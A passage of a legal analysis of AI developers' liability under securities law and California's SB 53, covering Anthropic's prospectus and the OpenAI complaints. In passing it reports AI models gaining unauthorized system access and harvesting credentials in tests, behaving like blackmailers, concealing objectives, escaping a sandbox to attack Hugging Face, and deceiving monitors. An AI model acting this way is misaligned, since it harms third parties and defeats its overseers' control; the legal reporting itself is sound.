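The developers might also invoke California's anti-SLAPP statute, which is meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for taking part in public debate. It lets a defendant ask the judge to strike a claim early. The request normally pauses discovery, and if the statute applies, the plaintiff must show that it has a realistic chance of winning. But in *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the Supreme Court of California held that the statute applies when the plaintiff is suing over the speech itself, not when the speech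 is merely evidence of another wrong. The statute also exempts some suits brought solely in the public interest. The nonprofits therefore have a good chance of defeating a motion to strike, as long as they don't ask for relief against the warnings themselves.

The developers have a stronger free-speech argument against the proposed order. They could argue that research and code are expression, and that the order would stop them from creating something before anyone knew whether it was harmful. The nonprofits would answer that the order limits what a system can do, whatever ideas it expresses, and that breaking into a database is not speech. As with the chatbot suits, much depends on how far higher courts extend First Amendment protection to AI models.

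### Whether the most candid developer suffers most

A developer's lawyer might conclude from the complaint that executives should stop talking about catastrophe. If the complaint quotes the most candid company most, the suit seems to penalize the candor that safety advocates want to encourage. The paragraphs that introduce the defendants' warnings give this concern some support, since they quote Anthropic and OpenAI several times each and Google and Meta once each.

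Yet the nonprofits want the same order against all five. Meta is a defendant even though Zuckerberg's remark about "important concerns" is mild enough to appear in almost any speech on technology policy. The nonprofits seem to have picked these companies because they build the most advanced systems. An order holding each company to its own best system would prevent those that were behind from catching up, however little they had said about the risks.

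The warnings in those paragraphs come mostly from public remarks, a blog post, testimony and a research paper, and none comes from a system card or a risk report. The nonprofits could have written the same paragraphs about Amodei even if Anthropic had stopped publishing risk reports years ago. A company that wanted to avoid being quoted this way would benefit more from restraining its chief executive than from canceling its safety publications, and it would still have to disclose the risks in its prospectus.

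In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) rejects the idea that such warnings are a sacrifice for the companies. He argues that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks, whereas cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. If he is right, the public would lose less from lawsuits that discourage these statements. But his argument also weakens the nonprofits' case, because a warning issued for strategic reasons is poor evidence that the danger is real.

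Candor about risk could still hurt a developer at trial. Amodei's estimate is an admission only against Anthropic, so Meta's experts could put the risk much lower without having to explain his estimate away. The nonprofits would need experts to answer Meta's, and those experts could cite the other developers' research. Meta's silence would therefore make the case against it more expensive to prove but would not remove Meta from the suit.

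## Securities claims: AI-washing cases and Anthropic's prospectus

A developer that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose catastrophic risk, because securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks to its business. Investors can also sue over voluntary statements, such as boasts about the company's safeguards. American regulators have so far applied these rules to AI mostly in cases of AI-washing, in which a company overstates to investors or customers what its AI does.

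### Overstated capability

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Two more followed in 2025.

| Defendant | The claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI learned from clients' own data to pick investments | It had never used the data that way | $225,000 |
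| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed a human, and the first version ran on another company's technology | An order to stop, but no fine |
| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate (2025) | Nate's app used AI to complete online purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | The SEC sought fines and repayment, and prosecutors filed criminal charges |

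The first three companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Saniger had raised more than $42 million, and the government alleged that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero.

Someone with access to the company could have checked each of these claims, such as whether Delphia had trained a model on its clients' data. The SEC did not have to argue about how intelligent the AI was, or whether an optimistic founder had misjudged it. The fines were small, but the firms were also small.

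### Overstated safety

The securities statutes do not distinguish claims about a product's capabilities from claims about its safety. The SEC and investors have sued over safety statements several times, for much larger sums.

In January 2019 a mining-waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Vale, the mining company that owned it, had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100% of its dams had certificates of stability. In *SEC v. Vale*, filed in 2022, the SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards, and had manipulated the audits behind the certificates. Vale denied the allegations, then settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

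The statement about the certificates was true, because Vale had them, but according to the SEC it was misleading because Vale left out how it had obtained them. An AI developer could mislead in the same way by announcing that all its models had passed their safety tests when its staff knew that the models behaved better whenever they recognized a test. Anthropic has published that limitation, which gives it a good answer to a claim of this kind. Stating limitations helps a company in a securities case, unlike in *Borel*, where a study's stated limitations counted against the manufacturers that relied on it.

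The SEC pursued Boeing over a safety claim that sounds like ordinary advertising. In November 2018, a month after a 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people, Boeing issued a press release calling the model "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the model's flight-control software posed an ongoing safety issue. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

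The investors who sued BP had less success. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP promised a new system for managing safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a huge oil spill. Investors alleged that BP had not told them the system covered only projects where BP owned all the equipment. BP leased the rig from Transocean. In 2012 a federal judge in Texas dismissed many of the claims about safety but let some proceed.

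A similar allegation could be made against an AI developer. Its frontier safety framework may cover the models it sells but not the experimental ones it tests, or its customers' traffic but not its contractors'. If investors would naturally read the framework as covering everything, the company should say what the framework leaves out.

In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit upheld a trial judge's ruling that investors who had bought BP shares before the spill could not sue as a class. They argued that BP had hidden how risky its drilling was, and that they would not have bought the shares if they had known. Both courts thought some investors might have bought anyway, so a court could not calculate everyone's losses in the same way. The Fifth Circuit did allow a class action by investors who had bought during the spill, when BP was allegedly understating how fast the oil was leaking.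 BP settled that claim for $175 million, having already paid the SEC a $525 million penalty over the same estimates.

So BP paid far more for its statements about an accident in progress than for its earlier statements about the risk of one. An AI developer should probably be more careful about its incident reports than about its forecasts. California's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of its losses of control would also interest OpenAI's investors, because the rule against securities fraud covers private companies too.

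### Materiality, intent and vague praise

A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when a statement concerns an event that might never happen, courts should weigh the event's probability against its magnitude.

This resembles Judge Hand's P × L, except that L is the company's own loss. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. The expected loss on an $83 share is 83 cents, whether the accident would kill a thousand people or a million. That might be enough to matter to an investor. But once an accident is bad enough to destroy the company, further harm does not make it more important to shareholders.

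Intent is often the hardest element for private investors to establish. Before discovery, they must plead facts that make fraud or recklessness at least as likely as an innocent explanation. The SEC can bring some charges over negligent statements, so it does not always have to prove intent.

A published safety assessment can help either side on intent. If an executive told investors that a model could not help anyone make a weapon, and the company had already reported the opposite in its own system card, a judge could infer recklessness. But if the company published the bad result itself, plaintiffs will find it harder to argue that the company was trying to hide that result.

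Suits over vague praise, known as puffery, fail at an earlier stage. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York dismissed a suit over a health insurer's statements that it had policies for complying with the law and took them seriously. The judges thought the statements were too generic for anyone to rely on. The following sentences are invented, but safety frameworks and system cards contain many like them.

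| Sentence | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is central to everything we build." | Vague praise | No evidence could clearly show it to be false |
| "Our safeguards are among the strongest in the industry." | Probably vague praise | There is no agreed way to rank safeguards |
| "Outside experts tested this model for three weeks before release." | Checkable fact | Contracts and access logs would show the dates |
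| "We monitor all internal use of our most capable models." | Checkable fact | The company's logs would show any gaps |
| "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards." | A promise, which is misleading if the company did not mean to keep it | Internal messages might show what it intended |
| "We believe the risk of catastrophic misuse is low." | An opinion, which may imply facts about how the company reached it | Test results and internal objections might contradict those facts |

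The Boeing case shows that statements in the first two rows are not completely safe. Courts read statements in context, and general reassurance just after an accident can imply that the company knows of no specific problem.

The sentence in the last row is the most important for risk reports. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued it over them. The US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that an investor would expect to hear, for example that its own lawyers had advised the opposite. A developer that honestly rates a risk "low" does not have to be right, but the rating could be misleading if the developer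 leaves out that the team that ran the tests strongly disagreed.

### Anthropic's registration statement

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company refers to its "commitment" to AI safety and says its charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A court would probably treat most of this language as vague praise.

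The risk factors are much more specific. They run to more than 90 pages, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who says long lists are normal. The risks on Anthropic's list, however, are unusual.

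Nolan quotes several of the warnings. Anthropic acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern that advanced AI could pose existential risks. It warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are.

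Anthropic writes that a catastrophic incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." An uninsured loss would come out of the company's assets, and so would fall on shareholders. The statement also implies that Anthropic expects some possible harms to be too large for anyone to compensate the victims.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It adds that its safety positions could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

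Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in business terms, such as regulation, reputation and liability, because risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money. This was partly right, though Anthropic also mentioned existential risk explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the mention is brief and in the passive voice, and that the filing as a whole plays down the danger. If he is right, 90 pages of warnings might not protect the company, because a court can find a document misleading if it mentions an important fact but obscures how serious it is. A shareholder would still have to identify something specific that Anthropic knew and understated.

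### Why a company warns its investors

The SEC's rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, and to avoid generic risks that apply to any business. Disclosing risks also helps protect the company, because an investor who has read a warning can't easily claim that the company hid the risk. Courts give companies more protection when their warnings are specific.

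Donald Trump's company, for example, sold $675 million in bonds to build the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, and wrote in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It did not, and the bondholders sued. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit dismissed the case (*In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 1993) because the prospectus had warned in detail of the reasons the casino might fail, including strong competition and its lack of an operating history. The judges added that a boilerplate warning about risk would not have been enough.

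Warnings also seem to do very little to reduce what investors will pay for a company's shares. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Investors may have thought the catastrophic risks remote, or reasoned that losing money on their shares would matter little to them if a catastrophe happened.

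### Liability without fault

Anthropic's lawyers also had to be careful because of those billions of dollars. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement, or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove intent or carelessness, and they usually do not have to show that they read the document. The US Supreme Court has described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

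Buyers can also sue the directors, everyone who signed the registration statement, and the banks that sold the shares. Unlike the company, these defendants can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. A bank's lawyers therefore have good reason to read a developer's system cards and ask its staff whether anything in them contradicts the prospectus.

The damages are roughly the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth when the buyer sued or sold it. Suppose Anthropic's shares fell to $60 after investors learned of a serious containment failure that the company had left out of its prospectus. Someone who had bought at the offering price of $83 could claim $23 a share. Someone who had bought at $111.50 could also claim only $23, because the $28.50 above the offering price does not count. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which implies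 about 980 million shares, so the total could reach $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something else, such as a rival's new model, had caused part of the fall.

Several rules reduce this exposure. Buyers generally have no section 11 damages while the shares trade above $83. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over, which becomes difficult once early investors start selling unregistered shares on the same market. Nobody can sue under section 11 more than three years after the offering, so a suit over an accident in 2030 would be too late. Section 11 also covers only what was misleading when the registration statement took effect, so a danger that nobody at Anthropic could have known about in November 2026 would not make the prospectus misleading.

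### Forecasts in a first offering

Since 1995 a federal statute has given public companies a safe harbor for many of their forecasts. A company is not liable to private plaintiffs for a "forward-looking statement" if it identifies the statement as one and includes meaningful warnings. Even without the warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Some people want to copy this safe harbor for AI safety disclosures.

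Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statute's protection for forecasts because buyers know so little about a company that has never published regular reports. Anthropic therefore cannot use the statute to defend a forecast in its prospectus. It can still rely on the older, judge-made doctrine from the Taj Mahal case, which produces similar results but gives the judge more discretion. Forecasts in its later annual reports can qualify for the statute's protection. A developer that remains private does not qualify, so a forecast in its safety framework has less protection against investors' claims than the same forecast by a listed competitor.

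Neither form of protection covers statements about the present. Cautionary language would not excuse a company that said "Our safeguards cover all contractor traffic" while the filters were off, because that is a statement of fact, unlike a forecast such as "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models."

### Risks that have already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook's recent scandal. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that privacy failures could harm its business, and its next two quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed.

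The *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the quarterly reports because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only a possibility when it has already occurred. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

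The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that improper use of its users' data could harm its business, without mentioning that it already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered when it published the warning, but the court held that the warning could still be misleading because the misuse had already happened. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. The SEC had separately fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 over the same sort of warning.

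The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit disagreed in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands. It reasoned that risk factors are about the future, so readers do not take them as a description of what has already happened. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based in the Ninth Circuit.

Anthropic seems to have written its prospectus with these cases in mind. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also wrote that AI models, including its own, "have"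 behaved in ways resembling blackmail, while a less careful company might have written only that they "could".

Other warnings are still phrased as possibilities. Anthropic wrote that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If shareholders could prove that this had already happened by November 2026 and that the company knew, they would have a claim much like the one against Facebook. The same applies to the warning that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline. Both are harder to judge than a data leak, because there is no identifiable date on which safety research falls behind.

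Companies that publish incidents as they happen are less likely to describe them to investors as hypothetical risks. Anthropic had already described the four break-ins publicly, so it could hardly have presented them that way. Alphabet could leave its risk factors unchanged only because it had kept its bug secret, and that secrecy led to a $350 million settlement over a bug that would otherwise have been only embarrassing.

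### The same warning in an injury suit

After an AI disaster, Anthropic could cite its prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to defeat a suit by shareholders who claimed that it had hidden the danger. The families of the dead could show a jury the same warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. The hearsay rule would not keep the warning out, and Anthropic could not withdraw it without alarming investors and inviting questions from the SEC. The nonprofits' complaint already quotes the prospectus.

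This conflict does the company little harm when its warnings are of the broadest kind, because they do not point to any particular precaution. Such warnings are also of limited use in defending against shareholders' claims, since shareholders could argue that they contained no information about the particular failure that lowered the share price.

Specific disclosures make the conflict much sharper because they give later victims more evidence to use against the company. The cases against Alphabet and Facebook push a company whose model has broken into someone's system to say so, rather than warn that a model might. If another Anthropic model breaks into a hospital's network a year later, the hospital can use that disclosure to show that Anthropic knew its test environments could fail.

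A prospectus can also supply a link to senior management, which a system card usually lacks and which a plaintiff needs for punitive damages in California. A company's chief executive and most of its directors must sign its registration statement. Their signatures prove that they approved the description of the risk, but not that they approved any lapse that caused the injury.

The other is a commercial motive. Anthropic had to tell investors how it plans to make money, so its prospectus describes both the danger and the commercial pressure to continue despite it. According to Mills, the company acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reads Anthropic as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A plaintiff's lawyer could present these statements as evidence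 that Anthropic put revenue before safety. They are still much weaker evidence than the Ford engineers' recommendation to delay a specific remedy.

A company should normally disclose a material fact in its prospectus, even when doing so gives injured people evidence for a lawsuit against it. Omitting the fact could cost the company billions of dollars under section 11, even if the omission was innocent, and the injured people could probably get the evidence in discovery anyway.

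A private company has more freedom to stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, even when another rule required disclosure. A statement that misleads by omission still violates it. A developer that raises money privately and tells its investors nothing about safety therefore has little exposure under that rule. Large investors are unlikely to accept this silence for long, and once they ask about safety, the developer has to answer honestly.

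### When public and internal figures differ

Investors may also compare what a company tells the public with the figures it uses internally. In *People v. ExxonMobil* (2019), New York's Attorney General accused Exxon of keeping two sets of numbers for the cost of climate regulation. Exxon had told investors that it planned for carbon to cost as much as $80 a ton by 2040, but it often used lower figures, such as $40, to evaluate its own projects, which made them look more profitable.

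The state sued under the Martin Act, New York's securities statute, which does not require proof of intent. Exxon won after a 12-day trial. Justice Barry Ostrager found that the figures measured different things. The higher one estimated how climate policies in general would affect energy demand, while the lower one estimated what Exxon would have to pay for emissions from a particular project. The state also produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. Ostrager stressed that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change.

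AI developers publish figures that look inconsistent. Anthropic's "low" rating for catastrophic risk from misalignment, for example, seems at first to conflict with Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put that chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026. The State of AI argues that an employee's public estimate could create legal exposure if it contradicted a prospectus that played down the risk.

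Under the reasoning in *ExxonMobil*, Anthropic should be able to explain the difference, because the rating covers one existing model and the two estimates cover AI in general. Hubinger considered current models low-risk. Exxon's defense, that its figures measured different things, would not help a developer whose internal and published figures described the same danger from the same model over the same period. For example, the developer would need a better explanation if its safety team put the chance of a model escaping its test environment at 5% and its prospectus called an escape "extremely unlikely".

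## Laws that require publication: California's SB 53 and its counterparts

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, so a developer that stays silent to avoid legal exposure now breaks the law. Developers can still decide how much to promise, but that decision matters more now because the law also requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

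### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

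| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public |
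| Summarize the risks of models used inside the company, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply, and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The legislature did not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (September 2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach". It also lists concessions to the bill's opponents, which removed a requirement for independent audits and kept the assessments of internal use out of public view. A developer must publish any material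 change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They may not redact to avoid lawsuits, so a developer can't black out a test result only because it would look bad to a jury. But the statute requires only summaries of risk assessments, so developers have some freedom over how much detail to include. They must also keep any redacted information in unredacted form for five years, which gives a plaintiff something specific to request in discovery.

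### "Foreseeable and material"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
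- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

Using the statute's vocabulary probably concedes very little in a future negligence case, though a developer's lawyers may worry about it because foreseeability is also an element of negligence. Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk shows that the company looked for such risks, which doesn't mean it found any. If it did find one, the finding would prove foreseeability even without the word. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that other governments adopt a definition in line with California's, including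 the phrase "foreseeable and material", so the company does not seem to regard the phrase as a dangerous concession.

The legislature's findings also weaken the position of developers that publish nothing. They mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI. A jury would not have to accept the findings, but a plaintiff could cite them against any developer that called such a harm unimaginable.

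Because the threshold is high, a developer could accurately report that its model poses no catastrophic risk even if the model could help someone kill ten people.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or a voluntary policy, because it is not limited to documents the statute requires.

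A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed the filters were running, and announced it without checking, might meet the first condition but fail the second.

A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden statement or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that broke its framework because it honestly misread it could still owe a penalty.

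For a company the size of Anthropic, $1 million is trivial, but the statute could cost developers much more through its effect on other lawsuits.

### Negligence and statutory violations

SB 53 lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for raising safety concerns, but it gives injured people no right to sue over a violation. It provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law," so injured people can still sue for negligence, and a violation of SB 53 might make their case easier to prove.

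In California, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the injured person belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

A late or incomplete report would rarely satisfy the second condition, because a missing document seldom injures anyone. A plaintiff would have a better chance if the developer had violated its own framework. Suppose a large developer's framework calls for two independent filters on biology questions, the developer runs only one, and someone uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run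 the second filter. They could instead argue for a presumption of negligence, because SB 53 required the developer to comply with its framework. They would still have to prove that the second filter would have stopped the attack.

The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and was not meant to set a standard of care. It could cite the legislature's findings, which describe the aim as "more transparency" and refer separately to developers "taking due care". It could also point out that the presumption would hold each company to a different standard, with the strictest applying to whichever company had promised the most. These are good arguments, and a court might well accept them. If the pathogen had killed only five people, the developer could add that the statute concerns much larger disasters.

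Complying with SB 53 would not prove that a developer was careful. Courts generally treat a safety statute's requirements as a minimum, and compliance deserves even less weight when the developer wrote the standard itself.

### Borrowing SB 53 through the UCL

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) offers a simpler route, because a plaintiff can often base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of a statute that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California let bank customers base a UCL claim on a federal disclosure law even though Congress had repealed the provision allowing customers to sue under it. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the UCL as intentionally broad.

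The legislature can bar private plaintiffs from basing a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on a violation of another statute. California's consumer privacy statute, for example, prohibits its use as the basis for a private suit under another law. SB 53 has no such provision. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under the UCL anyway. They could probably base a UCL claim for an injunction or repayment on a violation of SB 53 if they had lost money or property because of it. A business that bought access to a model because of a false claim about its safeguards might qualify.

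The Attorney General might gain even more from borrowing, which here means using a violation of SB 53 as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, the same as the maximum UCL penalty for 400 violations at $2,500 each. The UCL penalty could be far larger if a judge counted one violation per customer.

A developer with a good-faith defense under SB 53 might still lose under the UCL, where honesty is not a defense. The developer could argue that SB 53's good-faith exception shows that the legislature approved reasonable, honest mistakes. But under *Cel-Tech*, not prohibiting conduct is different from permitting it, and the exception only removes such statements from SB 53's own ban.

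### Compelled reports as evidence

A company's own statement is admissible against it even if the law required the statement. A system card published to comply with SB 53 is therefore as much an admission as one published voluntarily in 2024. Some accident-reporting laws make the reports they require inadmissible in damages suits, but SB 53 does not.

SB 53 exempts developers' confidential reports to the state from California's public records law, so a plaintiff can't get them through a records request. The exemption probably would not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copies in discovery.

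Mandatory publication changes how a jury sees a risk assessment more than it changes the rules of evidence. When every large developer has to publish one, a plaintiff's lawyer will find it harder to present a single company's report as a startling confession, and the company can take less credit for candor.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

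The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. The Midas Project argued that, at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

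OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

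The relevant part of the framework, which The Decoder had reprinted, contains the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but they introduce a description of how severe harm might occur, so the passage can be read either way. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

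If the Attorney General sued, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's framework means. Good faith could protect OpenAI from liability for publicly stating that it had complied, but would not excuse a failure to comply. OpenAI had also explained its reading of the framework in the system card. If a court considered that explanation a material change to the framework, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification.

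Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can basically choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, but must not break it or lie about it. That freedom also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the plan short.

### The July attack and the duty to report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reports that the law did not cover the attack.

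That may be right, but the statute also covers another kind of incident that requires no injury. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, which is not obviously the same as testing whether they would deceive OpenAI.

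According to Boone, California alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the agents did this in July, the state could argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack. It would still have to explain how such a limited break-in demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The rest of SB 53 applies even without a reportable incident. If OpenAI broke its framework by failing to monitor the agents, as the state alleges, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support a UCL claim.

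A report under SB 53 would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI instead announced the attack publicly, and the state later quoted the company's public statements against it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work was needed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller companies and protect established ones like OpenAI. A broader duty to report would also help OpenAI by requiring its competitors to disclose their own incidents.

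### New York and the European Union

California Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply.

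| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Reports to the government | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |
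| Private suits | No right for injured people to sue over a violation; other remedies remain | No right to sue over a violation | No immunity for developers that follow the code |

New York's courts might treat violations of safety statutes more severely than California's. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that the RAISE Act sets that kind of safety standard. But New York consumers have no close equivalent of the UCL's "unlawful" claim. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the same court held that violating a separate consumer statute was not enough by itself to support a private deception claim.

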